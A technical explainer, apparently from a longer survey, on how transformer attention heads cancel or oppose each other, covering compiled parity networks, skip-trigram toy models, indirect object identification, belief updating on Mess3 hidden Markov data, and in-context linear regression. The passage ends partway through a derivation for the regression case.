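The closest case is another parity network, though it contains no subtraction between heads. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) compiled a program that passes a running parity along the string into a 42-layer transformer. Their training objective rewards weights with a short description as well as accurate predictions. From random starts, the networks fitted strings of up to 20 bits perfectly but got only 60.4 per cent right on strings of 21 to 40 bits. With the compiled weights, accuracy was 100 per cent on both, and the description took about 870 bits, compared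 with 2.8 million from random starts. The optimiser therefore missed a solution that scores far better on the objective. However, Shaw and colleagues give only the scores for the compiled start and do not describe what further training did to it.

Shaw and colleagues' earlier work on the compiler includes a partial result on whether training keeps a compiled solution. They proved that if the training data require every rule in the program, the compiled feedforward weights are a strict optimum with respect to changes in one weight at a time. The loss in this theorem supervises the intermediate steps and penalises large weights. If the data leave some rule unused, the weights are no longer a strict optimum. This applies to the program that counts and looks up the answer, because strings of up to 20 bits never use its rules for higher counts. Training could change the weights for those rules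 without reducing accuracy on the training data.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that training can start from hand-built weights but easily becomes unstable. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes further training of compiled transformers on counting and on finding a maximum. The compiled weights are mostly zeros, which often caused instability and sudden spikes in the gradient, especially under adaptive optimisers such as Adam. The researchers therefore added noise with a scale of 0.001 to the weights and used gradient descent with momentum for 10,000 steps.

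The same procedure on Chiang and Cholak's network would have to start with short strings. Without layer normalisation, noise of 0.001 in the output bias is about a fifteenth of s at n = 10, but more than six times s at n = 100.

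## Skip-trigrams: one head cancels another's prediction unless a condition holds

A network that fails at parity may still learn heads with opposing contributions. In a simpler task, one head has to cancel another's prediction unless a certain token has appeared earlier in the text. Anthropic worked out how two heads can solve this task exactly, but the models it trained divided the task among their heads differently.

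The task is built from skip-trigrams, Elhage and colleagues' term for the patterns that a one-layer transformer without feedforward layers can learn. The skip-trigram A … B → C raises the prediction of C when the current token is B and A has occurred anywhere before it. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Vancouver … speaks → English". One head is enough for this pattern. The head's QK circuit makes "speaks" attend to "Vancouver", and its OV circuit makes attention to "Vancouver" raise the score for "English".

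### Two trigrams with the same first token

Suppose the tokens are numbers and a model has to learn both 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. When a head attends to token 0, its OV circuit receives only that token, so it writes the same vector whether the current token is 1 or 2. At best, the head can raise the probabilities of 4 and 5 equally, to at most one half each. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) calls such trigrams OV-incoherent.

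If the head attends to the current token instead, it can distinguish 1 from 2 but has no information about whether 0 occurred. Dividing attention between the current token and token 0 doesn't help, because any weight on 0 comes from the other positions. A prediction based on the current token therefore gets weaker when 0 is present, which is when the prediction is correct.

Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance. When there were more incompatible trigrams than heads, the models spread each trigram over at least two heads. Anthropic interpreted this as a form of superposition across heads, similar to the way a network can store more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

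Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) studied a simpler model with two heads and gave an exact algorithm for the task. After this work, the team was no longer confident in that interpretation. Two heads are enough for a large number of these trigrams, so a model with more trigrams than heads isn't necessarily short of heads.

### A predicting head and a cancelling head

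In the algorithm, a predicting head always attends to the current token and predicts as though 0 had occurred, raising the score for 4 after token 1 and for 5 after token 2. A cancelling head attends to token 0 if there is one and otherwise to the current token. It adds nothing when it attends to 0. When it attends to the current token, it writes the negative of the predicting head's output, so the prediction remains only if 0 has occurred.

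The two heads are opposed and equally strong, so the current token's effective weight is 0 when token 0 is absent and 1 when it is present. Token 0 is harmless to attend to, like the start marker in the earlier examples. Adding another trigram, such as 0 … 3 → 6, requires only another entry in each OV circuit and the matching attention scores, not another head.

In a numerical example, the vocabulary has 12 tokens, and the predicting head adds 10 to the logit of token 4 when the current token is 1. A logit is the score that the final softmax turns into a probability. All other logits are zero, and tokens elsewhere in the sequence contribute nothing. When token 0 is absent from the sequence, the correct output gives every token a probability of 1/12.

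| Is token 0 present? | Predicting head's weight on token 1 | Cancelling head's weight on token 1 | Logit of 4 | Probability of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| No | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.198 |
| No | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.402 |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.9995 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.996 |

An error of 0.2 in the cancelling head's weight is much more harmful when token 0 is absent. The head then reduces the logit from 10 to 2 instead of to 0, which raises the cross-entropy 0.26 nats above that of a uniform prediction. When token 0 is present, the same error reduces the logit from 10 to 8, and the cross-entropy is only about 0.004 nats.

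A larger OV circuit in the cancelling head can compensate for a lower attention weight, but only at one sequence length. Suppose the cancelling head's score for the current token exceeds its score for each other token by 4.5. With 11 positions, the current token's weight is 0.90, so an output of −11.1 instead of −10 cancels the predicting head's 10 logits. With 101 positions, the weight falls to 0.47. If the predicting head still puts nearly all its weight on the current token, 4.7 logits remain, and the model predicts 4 with a probability of about 0.91 although token 0 is absent.

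The cancellation is much more robust if both heads use the same scores for every token except 0. Without token 0, their attention patterns are identical, so their outputs cancel exactly at any length, even if both patterns are spread out. Suppose both heads have the lead of 4.5 and the cancelling head scores token 0 another 4.5 higher. When token 0 is present, the effective weight on the current token is 0.89 with 11 positions and 0.46 with 101. The probability of 4 falls from 0.998 to 0.90, so a longer sequence weakens the correct prediction but doesn't produce a false one.

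The predicting head attends only to the current token, so in a transformer with learned embeddings, the direct path from that token to the output could make the same prediction. The model would then need only one head, which does the cancelling. Anthropic's toy models had trivial embeddings and unembeddings, so they needed a second head to make the prediction.

### A condition can also reverse the sign

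The same competition for attention can make a contribution positive in one context and negative in another. In one example task, a model sees the first three letters of ACQT, ADQF, BCQF or BDQT and has to predict the fourth. T and F are equally likely given any one of A, B, C or D, so a sum of independent skip-trigrams can't solve the task, which is equivalent to exclusive or (XOR).

Two heads in one layer can solve it. The first attends to B if it is present, and otherwise to C or D, where it raises T for C and F for D. The second attends to A if it is present, and otherwise to C or D, where it raises F for C and T for D. Neither head writes anything when it attends to A or B, so the effective weight on the second letter is 1 after A and −1 after B. This construction, built by hand, proves that a one-layer transformer can represent more than a list of skip-trigrams.

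### Trained models divide the trigrams between heads

Anthropic reported that training divides the skip-trigrams between the heads, rather than cleanly producing a predicting head and a cancelling head.

This does not rule out cancellation. In the algorithm, the two heads could swap roles for token 2 while keeping them for token 1, because each token has its own attention scores and its own entry in the OV circuits. With five trigrams, there are 32 ways to assign the roles, and only two give one head all the predictions and the other all the cancellations. If training assigned the roles independently for each trigram, it would rarely produce this split, even if every trigram used cancellation. Anthropic does not report whether the heads cancel each other within each subset, so this explanation is untested.

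Other researchers later trained a one-layer model with four heads on five trigrams that all began with token 0. When they tested how the model stored each trigram by setting the outputs of other heads to zero, they found that four trigrams depended on one head each, while the fifth needed all four heads. The two-head algorithm could have handled all five trigrams, so the trained model used more heads than necessary. They did not work out how the four heads produced the fifth prediction, but they noticed that the heads did not appear to attend fully to token 0.

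*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small trained transformer whose second layer has eight heads of dimension 8 and copies skip-trigrams drawn from 12,800 classes. The heads' average attention to the correct token levels off at around 0.8. The paper offers preliminary evidence that the heads copy jointly, in superposition. If so, a head that looks imperfect by itself may suit its role alongside the others.

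### Squeezing five features into two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic tried a toy model that more closely resembles superposition in neurons. The researchers generated data from five heads with random, sparse attention patterns and OV circuits, and trained a model to reproduce their output with two heads. The model received the five patterns and learned a matrix that mixed them into two patterns. It used the same matrix to mix the five OV circuits.

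If uᵢ is the pair of mixing coefficients for original head i, the output before the final nonlinearity is

Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · uⱼ) Aᵢ X Mⱼ

where Aᵢ is head i's attention pattern, X contains the token vectors as rows and Mⱼ is head j's OV circuit, written to act on rows. The terms with i = j are the desired ones. The others apply one head's OV circuit to another head's pattern, and they would vanish only if the vectors uᵢ were all at right angles, which is impossible for five nonzero vectors in two dimensions. With five evenly spaced vectors of length 1, for example, the unwanted coefficients would be 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest.

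The pattern of learned vectors strongly resembled the geometry of neuron superposition when the OV circuits were sparse, but generally not when they were dense. Unwanted terms do less harm in sparse circuits because a feature often has nothing to interfere with.

This experiment shows that training can find overlapping features, but it doesn't test whether softmax heads can learn to subtract. The model mixes ready-made attention patterns linearly, so it can give a pattern a negative coefficient without learning two QK circuits that produce the difference.

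### Heads that rank tokens in opposite orders

Two researchers who followed up Anthropic's 2023 notes proposed a task in which the current token is always the same and the useful information is split between two earlier tokens. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4, which may be identical, along with irrelevant tokens from 5 to 11. At a final token 0, the model has to identify which of the ten possible unordered pairs of signals appeared.

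A trained one-layer model with two heads of dimension 5 reached perfect accuracy. Each head attended almost entirely to the signal it ranked highest among those present. One head ranked the signals 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other ranked them in the reverse order, so the heads attended to different signals whenever the two present differed.

Each head's output can also reflect which tokens its attention rules out. When the first head attends to 3, the sequence cannot contain a 2, because the head would have attended to that instead. It therefore raises the pairs (3,3), (3,4) and (1,3), but not (2,3). For a sequence containing 3 and 4, the other head attends to 4 and raises (4,4), (3,4) and (2,4). Only (3,4) is raised by both heads. If 3 occurs twice, the first head makes the same contribution as before and the second raises (3,3) and (2,3), so (3,3) is the only pair that both raise.

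The trained heads also lower the scores of some wrong pairs, but the scheme would work without negative outputs. The correct pair gets two contributions, and any other pair gets at most one. The heads have complementary attention patterns and don't need opposite OV circuits.

Another researcher objected that a single head can solve the task more simply, by attending equally to both signal positions. The head's OV circuit would add 3 to the pair that contains the attended signal twice, and 2 to each pair that contains it once. For signals 3 and 4, the sum is 4 for the correct pair (3,4), 3 for (3,3) and (4,4), and 2 or 0 for the rest. For a repeated 3, the pair (3,3) gets 6 and the other pairs containing 3 get 4. Splitting attention equally halves these numbers, but a larger OV circuit can restore them. On this view, the ten pairs did not have to share two heads in superposition, because one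 head is enough for the task.

This solution needs a head dimension of at least 4 to keep the four signals apart. One of the two researchers accepted the objection for heads of that size and replied that the two had found the same solution on paper before training any models. But two heads of dimension 1 also solved the task perfectly, and the researcher thought this case did depend on the ranking scheme. The original analysis is less clear about small heads, because below dimension 3 some models divided their attention between signals in ways that were harder to interpret.

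The researcher also reported that two larger heads still learned the opposite rankings instead of the simpler solution. The objector suggested that each head might only be able to approximate the required table, so opposite rankings let the heads' errors cancel. If so, the cancellation corrects an approximation instead of computing the answer. The researcher later agreed that interference between heads is not enough to establish superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) similarly reserves the term for layers whose computations outnumber the heads they are distributed over.

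### Two heads for indirect objects

In indirect object identification, a model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with Mary, the name that occurs only once. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the task to sequences of a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a separator, after which the model must give the other name. Six possible names make 60 sequences, and the model trained on all of them in every batch.

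A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent. With two heads, the model solved the task perfectly, without feedforward layers or layer normalisation.

Two opposed heads could solve the task simply. One head could attend equally to the first two names and copy them, adding half of the correct name and half of the repeated one. The other could attend to the third name, which is the repeated one, and subtract half of it. That would leave half of the correct name, and both heads' attention could depend on position alone.

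In the trained model, one head attended about equally to the first two names and raised both, as in the simple solution. The other head instead divided its attention between the repeated name in the third position and the correct name, and its output pointed most closely in the direction "correct minus incorrect". When added, the two outputs reinforce the correct name and cancel the incorrect one.

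The OV circuits are not negatives of each other. Adhikari divided the sum of each circuit's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. The summing head scored 1, so its negative would score −1, but the contrasting head scored 0.55. The heads oppose each other along the direction of the incorrect name in a given sequence rather than for every token, so a single effective weight cannot describe their combined action.

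The average attention patterns do not fully explain how the contrasting head works. The answer is John for "John, Mary, Mary" and Mary for "Mary, John, John". If the summing head gave exactly equal weights to the first two positions, and the contrasting head gave exactly equal weights to the first and third, each head would produce the same output for both sequences, because an OV circuit is linear and each head would be summing the same two names. The weights must therefore differ from these averages on at least some inputs, and those differences must distinguish the two answers.

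### From toy models to language models

In trained language models, tokens often compete for a head's attention, as token 0 does in Anthropic's algorithm. Friedman and colleagues studied the heads of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and found what they call absence rules in over a quarter of the features they examined, even in the first layer. Under these rules, a distractor token receives more attention than the token that would trigger a prediction, and lowers that prediction. In their illustration, "Montreal … speaks" suppresses "English", even though a Canadian city usually promotes it. One head is enough because the values supply the sign, as in the later parity constructions.

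Language models also distribute a single function over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained replacements for attention layers, each containing thousands of narrow heads, and found that about 25 per cent of these narrow heads were spread across several of the original heads. But heads can share a function without opposing each other. One narrow head, which predicts "you" when earlier text suggests it, drew almost equally on two original heads in the small language model Pythia-160M, and both of those heads continue repeated sequences.

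Bushnaq and colleagues also found functions shared across heads when they split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts. Most of the query and key parts in the layer they studied spanned several heads. Removing one query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The OV circuits of these heads mostly read from and wrote to different directions, and their OV matrices were generally about as similar to each other as random matrices. The heads therefore seem to attend to the same tokens to carry different information, not to cancel each other.

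In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for one layer at a time with 100,000 features, each able to move information using its own linear combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues treated this as moderate evidence for superposition across heads. They also found evidence that models spread attention features across layers, since a dictionary trained jointly on two layers needed about half as many active features as separate dictionaries.

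Some of the features had negative weights. A common type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues suggested that it might detect changes between neighbouring tokens, like an edge detector in an image, but they did not know what behaviour these features support. A negative coefficient in a fitted replacement also doesn't prove that the original heads have opposite OV circuits.

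The replacement also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain why a head attends to one token instead of another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for studying this. In an earlier attempt to reconstruct attention scores from features, Jermyn and colleagues found many features that cancelled each other for no apparent benefit. Half contributed positive scores and half negative ones, with no net effect on the reconstruction error.

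## Data from a hidden Markov model: a second head supplies the negative terms

Heads can divide the skip-trigram task in several ways, so you can't tell from a trained model's success how much cancellation it uses. Data from a hidden Markov model allow a sharper test because the weight each earlier token should receive can be calculated in advance. For some parameters, these weights alternate between positive and negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on such data in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). One head was enough when all the weights were positive, but not when the signs alternated. In that case, models with two heads learned opposed OV outputs that together followed the calculated pattern.

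### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model is a random process whose state an observer cannot see. At each step the process moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a visible token. To predict the next token well, an observer has to infer the state from the tokens so far.

These experiments use Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens (0, 1 and 2), one for each state. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x and moves to each of the other two with probability x, where x is at most 1/2. The resulting state then emits its own token with probability α and each of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2. The states persist when x is small, and the tokens are good evidence about them when α is close to 1.

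The observer's belief about the state is a list of three probabilities. Before any token arrives, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because the three states are equally common in the long run. If α = 0.6 and the first token is 0, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). For each further token, the observer first adjusts the probabilities for a possible change of state, then multiplies each by that state's chance of emitting the new token, and rescales the results to sum to one. With x = 0.15, the first step changes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), and a second 0 then raises the first entry to 0.735.

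Each move multiplies the difference between the belief and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) by the same number, ζ = 1 − 3x. In the example ζ is 0.55, so the first entry's excess over one third falls from 0.267 to 0.147. The transition matrix has the eigenvalue 1 once and the eigenvalue ζ twice.

Transformers trained on Mess3 represent these beliefs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated the correct belief for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the 64-dimensional residual stream of a trained model. The correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and the regression recovered the same fractal from the final layer. The fractal appeared gradually during training. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the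 regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce the fractal by itself.

### A sum of separate corrections

Exact updating works as a chain. Each belief depends on the one before, and the influence of a token depends on the tokens around it. An attention head in the first layer can't reproduce this chain, because the vector it takes from a position depends only on what that position holds, and the head adds these vectors together. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore wrote down what the update becomes if every token has to contribute separately. Their constrained belief update is

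r(d) = π + Σₛ ζ^(d−s) (p(zₛ) − π)

where the sum runs over all positions s up to the present position d. Here π is the starting belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), zₛ is the token at position s, and p(z) is the belief after seeing the token z alone. The bracket is the correction that one token would justify by itself. The factor ζ^(d−s) is the share of that correction that remains after d − s moves.

For two 0s with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, this sum gives the first state a probability of 0.747, close to the exact 0.735. After a long run of 0s it gives 0.93, while the exact belief levels off at 0.82. The sum overshoots because it counts each 0 in full, although a repeated 0 provides less information than the first.

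In the trained models, the activations after attention formed the pattern of the constrained update, and the activations after the feedforward layer formed the pattern of exact beliefs. The feedforward layer can turn the first pattern into the second because it is nonlinear, but it works on each position separately, so attention must already have collected the information from earlier tokens. The fit after attention was closest for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and got gradually worse outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues proposed the constrained update as a hypothesis and tested it against trained models, but they did not prove that it has the lowest loss a single attention layer could achieve.

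Mess3 is convenient because a single sequence of powers, 1, ζ, ζ², ζ³ and so on, determines how much each past token counts. For other processes, the transition matrix may have several eigenvalues below 1, each contributing its own sequence.

### One head for a positive eigenvalue

If x is below 1/3, ζ is positive and so are all its powers. Softmax produces this kind of decay easily, since a score that falls by a constant amount per step gives weights that shrink by a constant factor. For ζ = 0.55 the score has to fall by about 0.6 per step.

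Softmax weights sum to 1, but the required weights sum to 1 only at the first position, rising to 1.55 at the second and nearly 2.22 far into the sequence. The OV vectors, which attended positions contribute through the OV circuit, can make up the difference, because only the product of attention weight and OV vector has to equal the formula's correction for each earlier token. If a position receives half as much attention, an OV vector twice as long gives the same product.

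The attention weight on the present token is less constrained, because the token's own embedding is already in the residual stream and can supply part of its correction. Each position can therefore put its leftover attention on itself. The training sequences had no start marker to absorb that attention instead.

For x = 0.15, one set of weights that satisfies all these conditions looks like this from the fourth position:

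| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 (present) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.450 |
| Relative length of OV vector | 1 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Product | 0.166 | 0.303 | 0.550 | 1 |

The products are the powers of 0.55, and the attention weights sum to one. The first position receives more attention than the second despite being further away, but its OV vector is less than half as long. This irregularity starts at position 2, which has only one earlier token and therefore gives position 1 all the attention it does not give itself, 0.55 in this solution. The weight on position 1 then has to shrink from that higher value by a factor of 0.55 per step.

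The trained model had the same irregularity. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the second position attended to the first much more strongly than any later position attended to the one just before it. The OV vectors were correspondingly shorter at the first position and nearly equal in length at the others. They fell into three clusters, one per token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present and decayed with distance at close to the predicted rate.

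These predictions relate the attention weights and OV vectors to each other. For example, given the weight from position 2 to position 1, the theory determines the weight on position 1 from every later position and the length of position 1's OV vector. It does not determine that first weight, so the comparison takes one attention weight per source position from the trained model. The theory also predicts the token embeddings, which should be parallel to the OV vectors. They were parallel, and their lengths matched the prediction from the third position onwards, but at the first two positions they pointed the opposite way, for reasons Piotrowski and colleagues do not know.

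### Alternating signs need a second head

At x = 1/3, the next state is equally likely to be any of the three, so past tokens carry no information about it and ζ is zero. Above 1/3, the process is less likely to stay in a state than to move to either of the others, so evidence that it was in state 1 at the previous step is evidence against its being in state 1 now.

Take x = 0.45, where the process stays put with probability 0.1 and ζ is −0.35. If the process is in state 1 now, the chance that it is there after one step is 0.1, below one third. After two steps the chance is 0.415, above one third, because the process has often left and come back. The corrections therefore need the weights 1, −0.35, 0.1225, −0.043, 0.015 and so on, going back from the present token.

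One head cannot produce this sequence. The same token has to count positively for a query two steps later and negatively for a query three steps later, but its OV vector in that head is the same for both queries.

With two heads, one can attend to tokens at even distances and add their corrections, while the other attends to odd distances and subtracts them. This is the split into two positive patterns that works for any row of signed weights. Far into a sequence at x = 0.45, an exact split looks like this:

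| Distance back | Required weight | Adding head's attention | Subtracting head's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.878 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.878 |
| 2 | 0.1225 | 0.107 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.043 | 0 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.013 |

Each head's attention is multiplied by ζ², or 0.1225, every two steps, so the attention score drops by 2.1 from one favoured position to the next. The two heads' patterns are identical apart from a shift of one position, and the OV circuits account for all of the difference in overall size between the even and odd terms. The adding head multiplies the corrections by 1.14, and the subtracting head multiplies them by −0.40.

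The effective weights in each row then sum to 1.14 − 0.40 = 0.74. This is the required total far into a sequence, but not at the beginning, where the required weights sum to 1 at the first position, 0.65 at the second and 0.77 at the third. As in the one-head case, the embeddings and the lengths of the early OV vectors have to make up for these differences.

The attention patterns of real softmax heads overlap, which the prediction allows because it only restricts the difference between the two heads' contributions. For every earlier position, the first head's attention weight times the length of its OV vector, minus the same product for the second head, must be proportional to ζ^(d−s). Many solutions satisfy this, and the simplest is the strict division into even and odd distances.

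Piotrowski and colleagues found that models with two heads converged to the predicted form. For each token, the OV vectors of the two heads pointed in opposite directions. Averaged over all input sequences, the two attention patterns acted as the positive and negative parts of the weights, and their combination reproduced the alternating decay. The models were small, with one transformer layer, vectors of 64 entries and 256 feedforward units. They were trained on about 15 million tokens with Adam and an ordinary next-token loss. The training procedure did not use the hidden states or explicitly require the heads to oppose each other.

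This is stronger evidence that training can find opposed heads than the two-head toy models for skip-trigrams or indirect objects provide. In the indirect-object model, the heads opposed each other only along one direction for a given input. Here they oppose each other for all three tokens, so each position has a single effective weight. Averaging over sequences could hide variation between inputs, but in Mess3 the weights should depend only on distance, and they nearly did in the one-head models.

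The arrangement resembles the last layer of Chiang and Cholak's parity network, but here the transformer learns it in training. This supports the view that subtraction is not what makes parity hard. In Mess3 with x = 0.45, the squares of all the required weights sum to only 1.14, including 1 from the present token, so the function a transformer must learn stays smooth as sequences get longer.

### What a single head loses

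When x was above 1/3, one-head models captured only part of the belief geometry and made worse predictions. The clearest failure was at x = 0.5, where the process changes state at every step and ζ reaches its lowest value, −0.5. The one-head model's pattern of beliefs was visibly wrong, while the two-head model's closely matched the correct one. Across the parameter settings tested, one layer with two heads was enough for a low KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the optimal ones.

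A single head can still compute most of the sum. The embedding can supply the positive correction for the present token while the head subtracts at odd distances, which omits only the small terms at distances 2, 4 and so on. If tokens are weak evidence about the state, the benefit of each term is roughly proportional to its squared weight, and the best one-head solution misses a fraction ζ⁴/(1 + ζ²) of the total improvement over random guessing. This fraction is about 1.3 per cent at x = 0.45 and 5 per cent at x = 0.5. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.5, the total improvement is only about 0.0085 nats per token, so the second head adds roughly 0.0004 nats per token.

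This estimate is a lower bound on the loss of a trained one-head model, which may not find the best compromise. The benefit of opposed heads also rises steeply with α, because every term matters more when tokens are more reliable. Even so, the estimate suggests that gradient descent can find opposed heads when their benefit is small, at least in a model this small with little else to learn.

The two-head models are less fully explained than the one-head models. Beliefs over three states vary in only two dimensions. With α = 0.6, three dimensions account for 98.6 per cent of the variance in the stream after attention at x = 0.15, but only 89.1 per cent at x = 0.5, where it takes five dimensions to reach 98.5 per cent. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that the alternating signs may cause the extra dimensions, but they do not settle the question.

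### More layers and other processes

The detailed predictions concern the first attention layer of small models, and they hold less exactly if that layer has many heads. The conference version of the paper extends the analysis to deeper networks, where Piotrowski and colleagues describe later layers as refining the constrained beliefs. Simplex (2025), the research organisation where Riechers and Shai work, judged in a progress report that the theory fits the activations after attention well "though not perfectly", and mentioned several leads on the remaining deviations.

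Some processes give the constrained update almost no information to use. Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits, then their exclusive or, and then starts again. No two tokens in its output are correlated, so separate corrections from single tokens cannot improve the prediction, whatever their signs. The transformer still represented the correct beliefs, spread over several layers, so it must have combined tokens in some way other than a weighted sum.

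Separate contributions seem to be common where they are useful. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a different three-state hidden Markov model. Its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens, in which each token again adds its own term. They then gave pre-trained language models prompts generated by hidden Markov models. In Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, they replaced the part of the activations that encoded a candidate algorithm's prediction with the corresponding part from another prompt. Across the two kinds of data they compared, this changed the output most effectively when the algorithm was a predictor based on a short window of recent tokens. However, they used only transition matrices with positive eigenvalues, so their experiments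 did not include the alternating case.

Real data may mix several hidden processes, which changes how many heads a model needs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined three Mess3 processes and two others into a single stream with a vocabulary of 432 tokens. The trained transformers kept the beliefs about each process in a separate subspace of about two dimensions, nearly orthogonal to the others, even when they had room for a joint representation. The study examines this geometry, not what individual heads do.

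If processes occupy separate subspaces, two heads' outputs can oppose each other in one subspace and align in another. For example, if one Mess3 process has ζ = 0.4 and a second has ζ = −0.35, one head can attend in proportion to 0.4ⁿ + (−0.35)ⁿ at distance n, and the other in proportion to 0.4ⁿ − (−0.35)ⁿ. Neither expression is ever negative. Adding the heads' outputs in the first subspace gives the steady decay for the first process, and subtracting them in the second gives the alternating weights for the other. Two heads are therefore enough in principle for both processes, even though one process needs negative weights. Comparing only the heads' overall OV matrices would show them to be neither parallel nor opposite.

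Piotrowski and colleagues leave the question of why gradient descent arrives at these circuits to future work. They also did not restart training from a perturbed solution, so their results show that training found the opposed heads, but not how stable those heads are under further training.

Longer training runs suggest that the constrained and exact beliefs may both only approximate what a network finally learns. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on Mess3 for 10 million steps each. The error in the represented beliefs fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of steps. In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the error rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs, so it passes close to them during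 training and then settles on a nearby representation that it can express.

Those runs used α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, which makes ζ positive, so no head needed to subtract. These values are also well outside the range where the constrained update fits best. After two identical tokens, the update would give one state a "probability" of 1.29, so the rest of the network has much more to correct.

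## In-context linear regression: opposed heads emerge from a random start

In linear regression, the sign of a token's weight depends on what the token contains, whereas in the hidden Markov data it depends only on how far back the token is. The model reads pairs of inputs and outputs and must predict the output for a new input. Examples that resemble the new input should get positive weights, and examples that point the opposite way should get negative ones. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax transformers on this task from random weights. With two or more heads, the models learned opposed heads that subtract one nearly uniform average from another, and the gradient of the loss explains much of how these heads emerged.

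### The task and the model

Each prompt contains L = 40 examples of an unknown linear rule. An example pairs an input x, a list of d = 5 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, with an output y = β · x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.1. Each prompt has its own five coefficients β, shared by all its examples. A query input x_q follows the examples, and the model has to predict its output. The model's weights don't change while it reads the prompt, so it has to infer the rule from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

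The coefficients each have variance 1/5, so β · x has a variance of 1. Always predicting zero therefore gives a mean squared error of 1.1, while a model that knew β would still have an error of 0.1 from the noise.

Each example is one token that holds both x and y, and the query token holds x_q and a zero in place of y. The model has a single attention layer without feedforward layers, layer normalisation or position encodings. The query attends to the 40 examples but not to itself, and the prediction is the heads' output in the query's y entry. He et al. trained all the weight matrices with Adam for 500,000 steps, using new prompts at every step.

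### What the heads learned

Although the matrices could have taken many forms, two numbers were enough to describe each trained head. The QK circuit gives example l the score ω xₗ · x_q, so where the head attends depends on the inputs and not on the outputs. The OV circuit passes on μ yₗ and ignores the input. The model's prediction is then

ŷ = Σₕ μₕ Σₗ Aₗ⁽ʰ⁾ yₗ, with Aₗ⁽ʰ⁾ proportional to exp(ωₕ xₗ · x_q)

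A head with positive ω attends most to examples similar to the query, and one with negative ω to examples that point away from the query. In every active head, μ had the same sign as ω.

| Number of heads | QK scale ω | OV scale μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.50 and −3.50 |
| 4 | 0.13 in one head, −0.13 in two, 0 in one | 3.5 in one head, −3.5 in total in two, 0 in one |

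The four-head model computes the same prediction as the two-head model. Two of its heads share the negative role, and one is idle. Idle heads appeared in some runs with three or four heads, depending on the random start. Changing the optimiser, batch size or learning rate made little difference to these findings.

One OV circuit is the negative of the other, so each example's effective weight is 3.5 times the difference between its two attention weights. The effective weights sum to zero across examples. Suppose the query has a typical length of √5 and an example's inner product with it is 2.24. The positive head gives this example about 0.032 of its attention and the negative head gives it about 0.018, while uniform attention would give it 0.025. The example's effective weight is then 0.048. If the inner product is −2.24 instead, the two attention weights swap and the effective weight is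 −0.048. Both attention maps look almost uniform, although the prediction depends entirely on the difference between them.

### Subtraction removes the mean response

An expansion for small scores shows what the pair computes. If γ is a small positive QK scale, exp(γs) is close to 1 + γs, and the attention weight on example l is approximately

Aₗ ≈ (1/L) (1 + γ (xₗ − x̄) · x_q)

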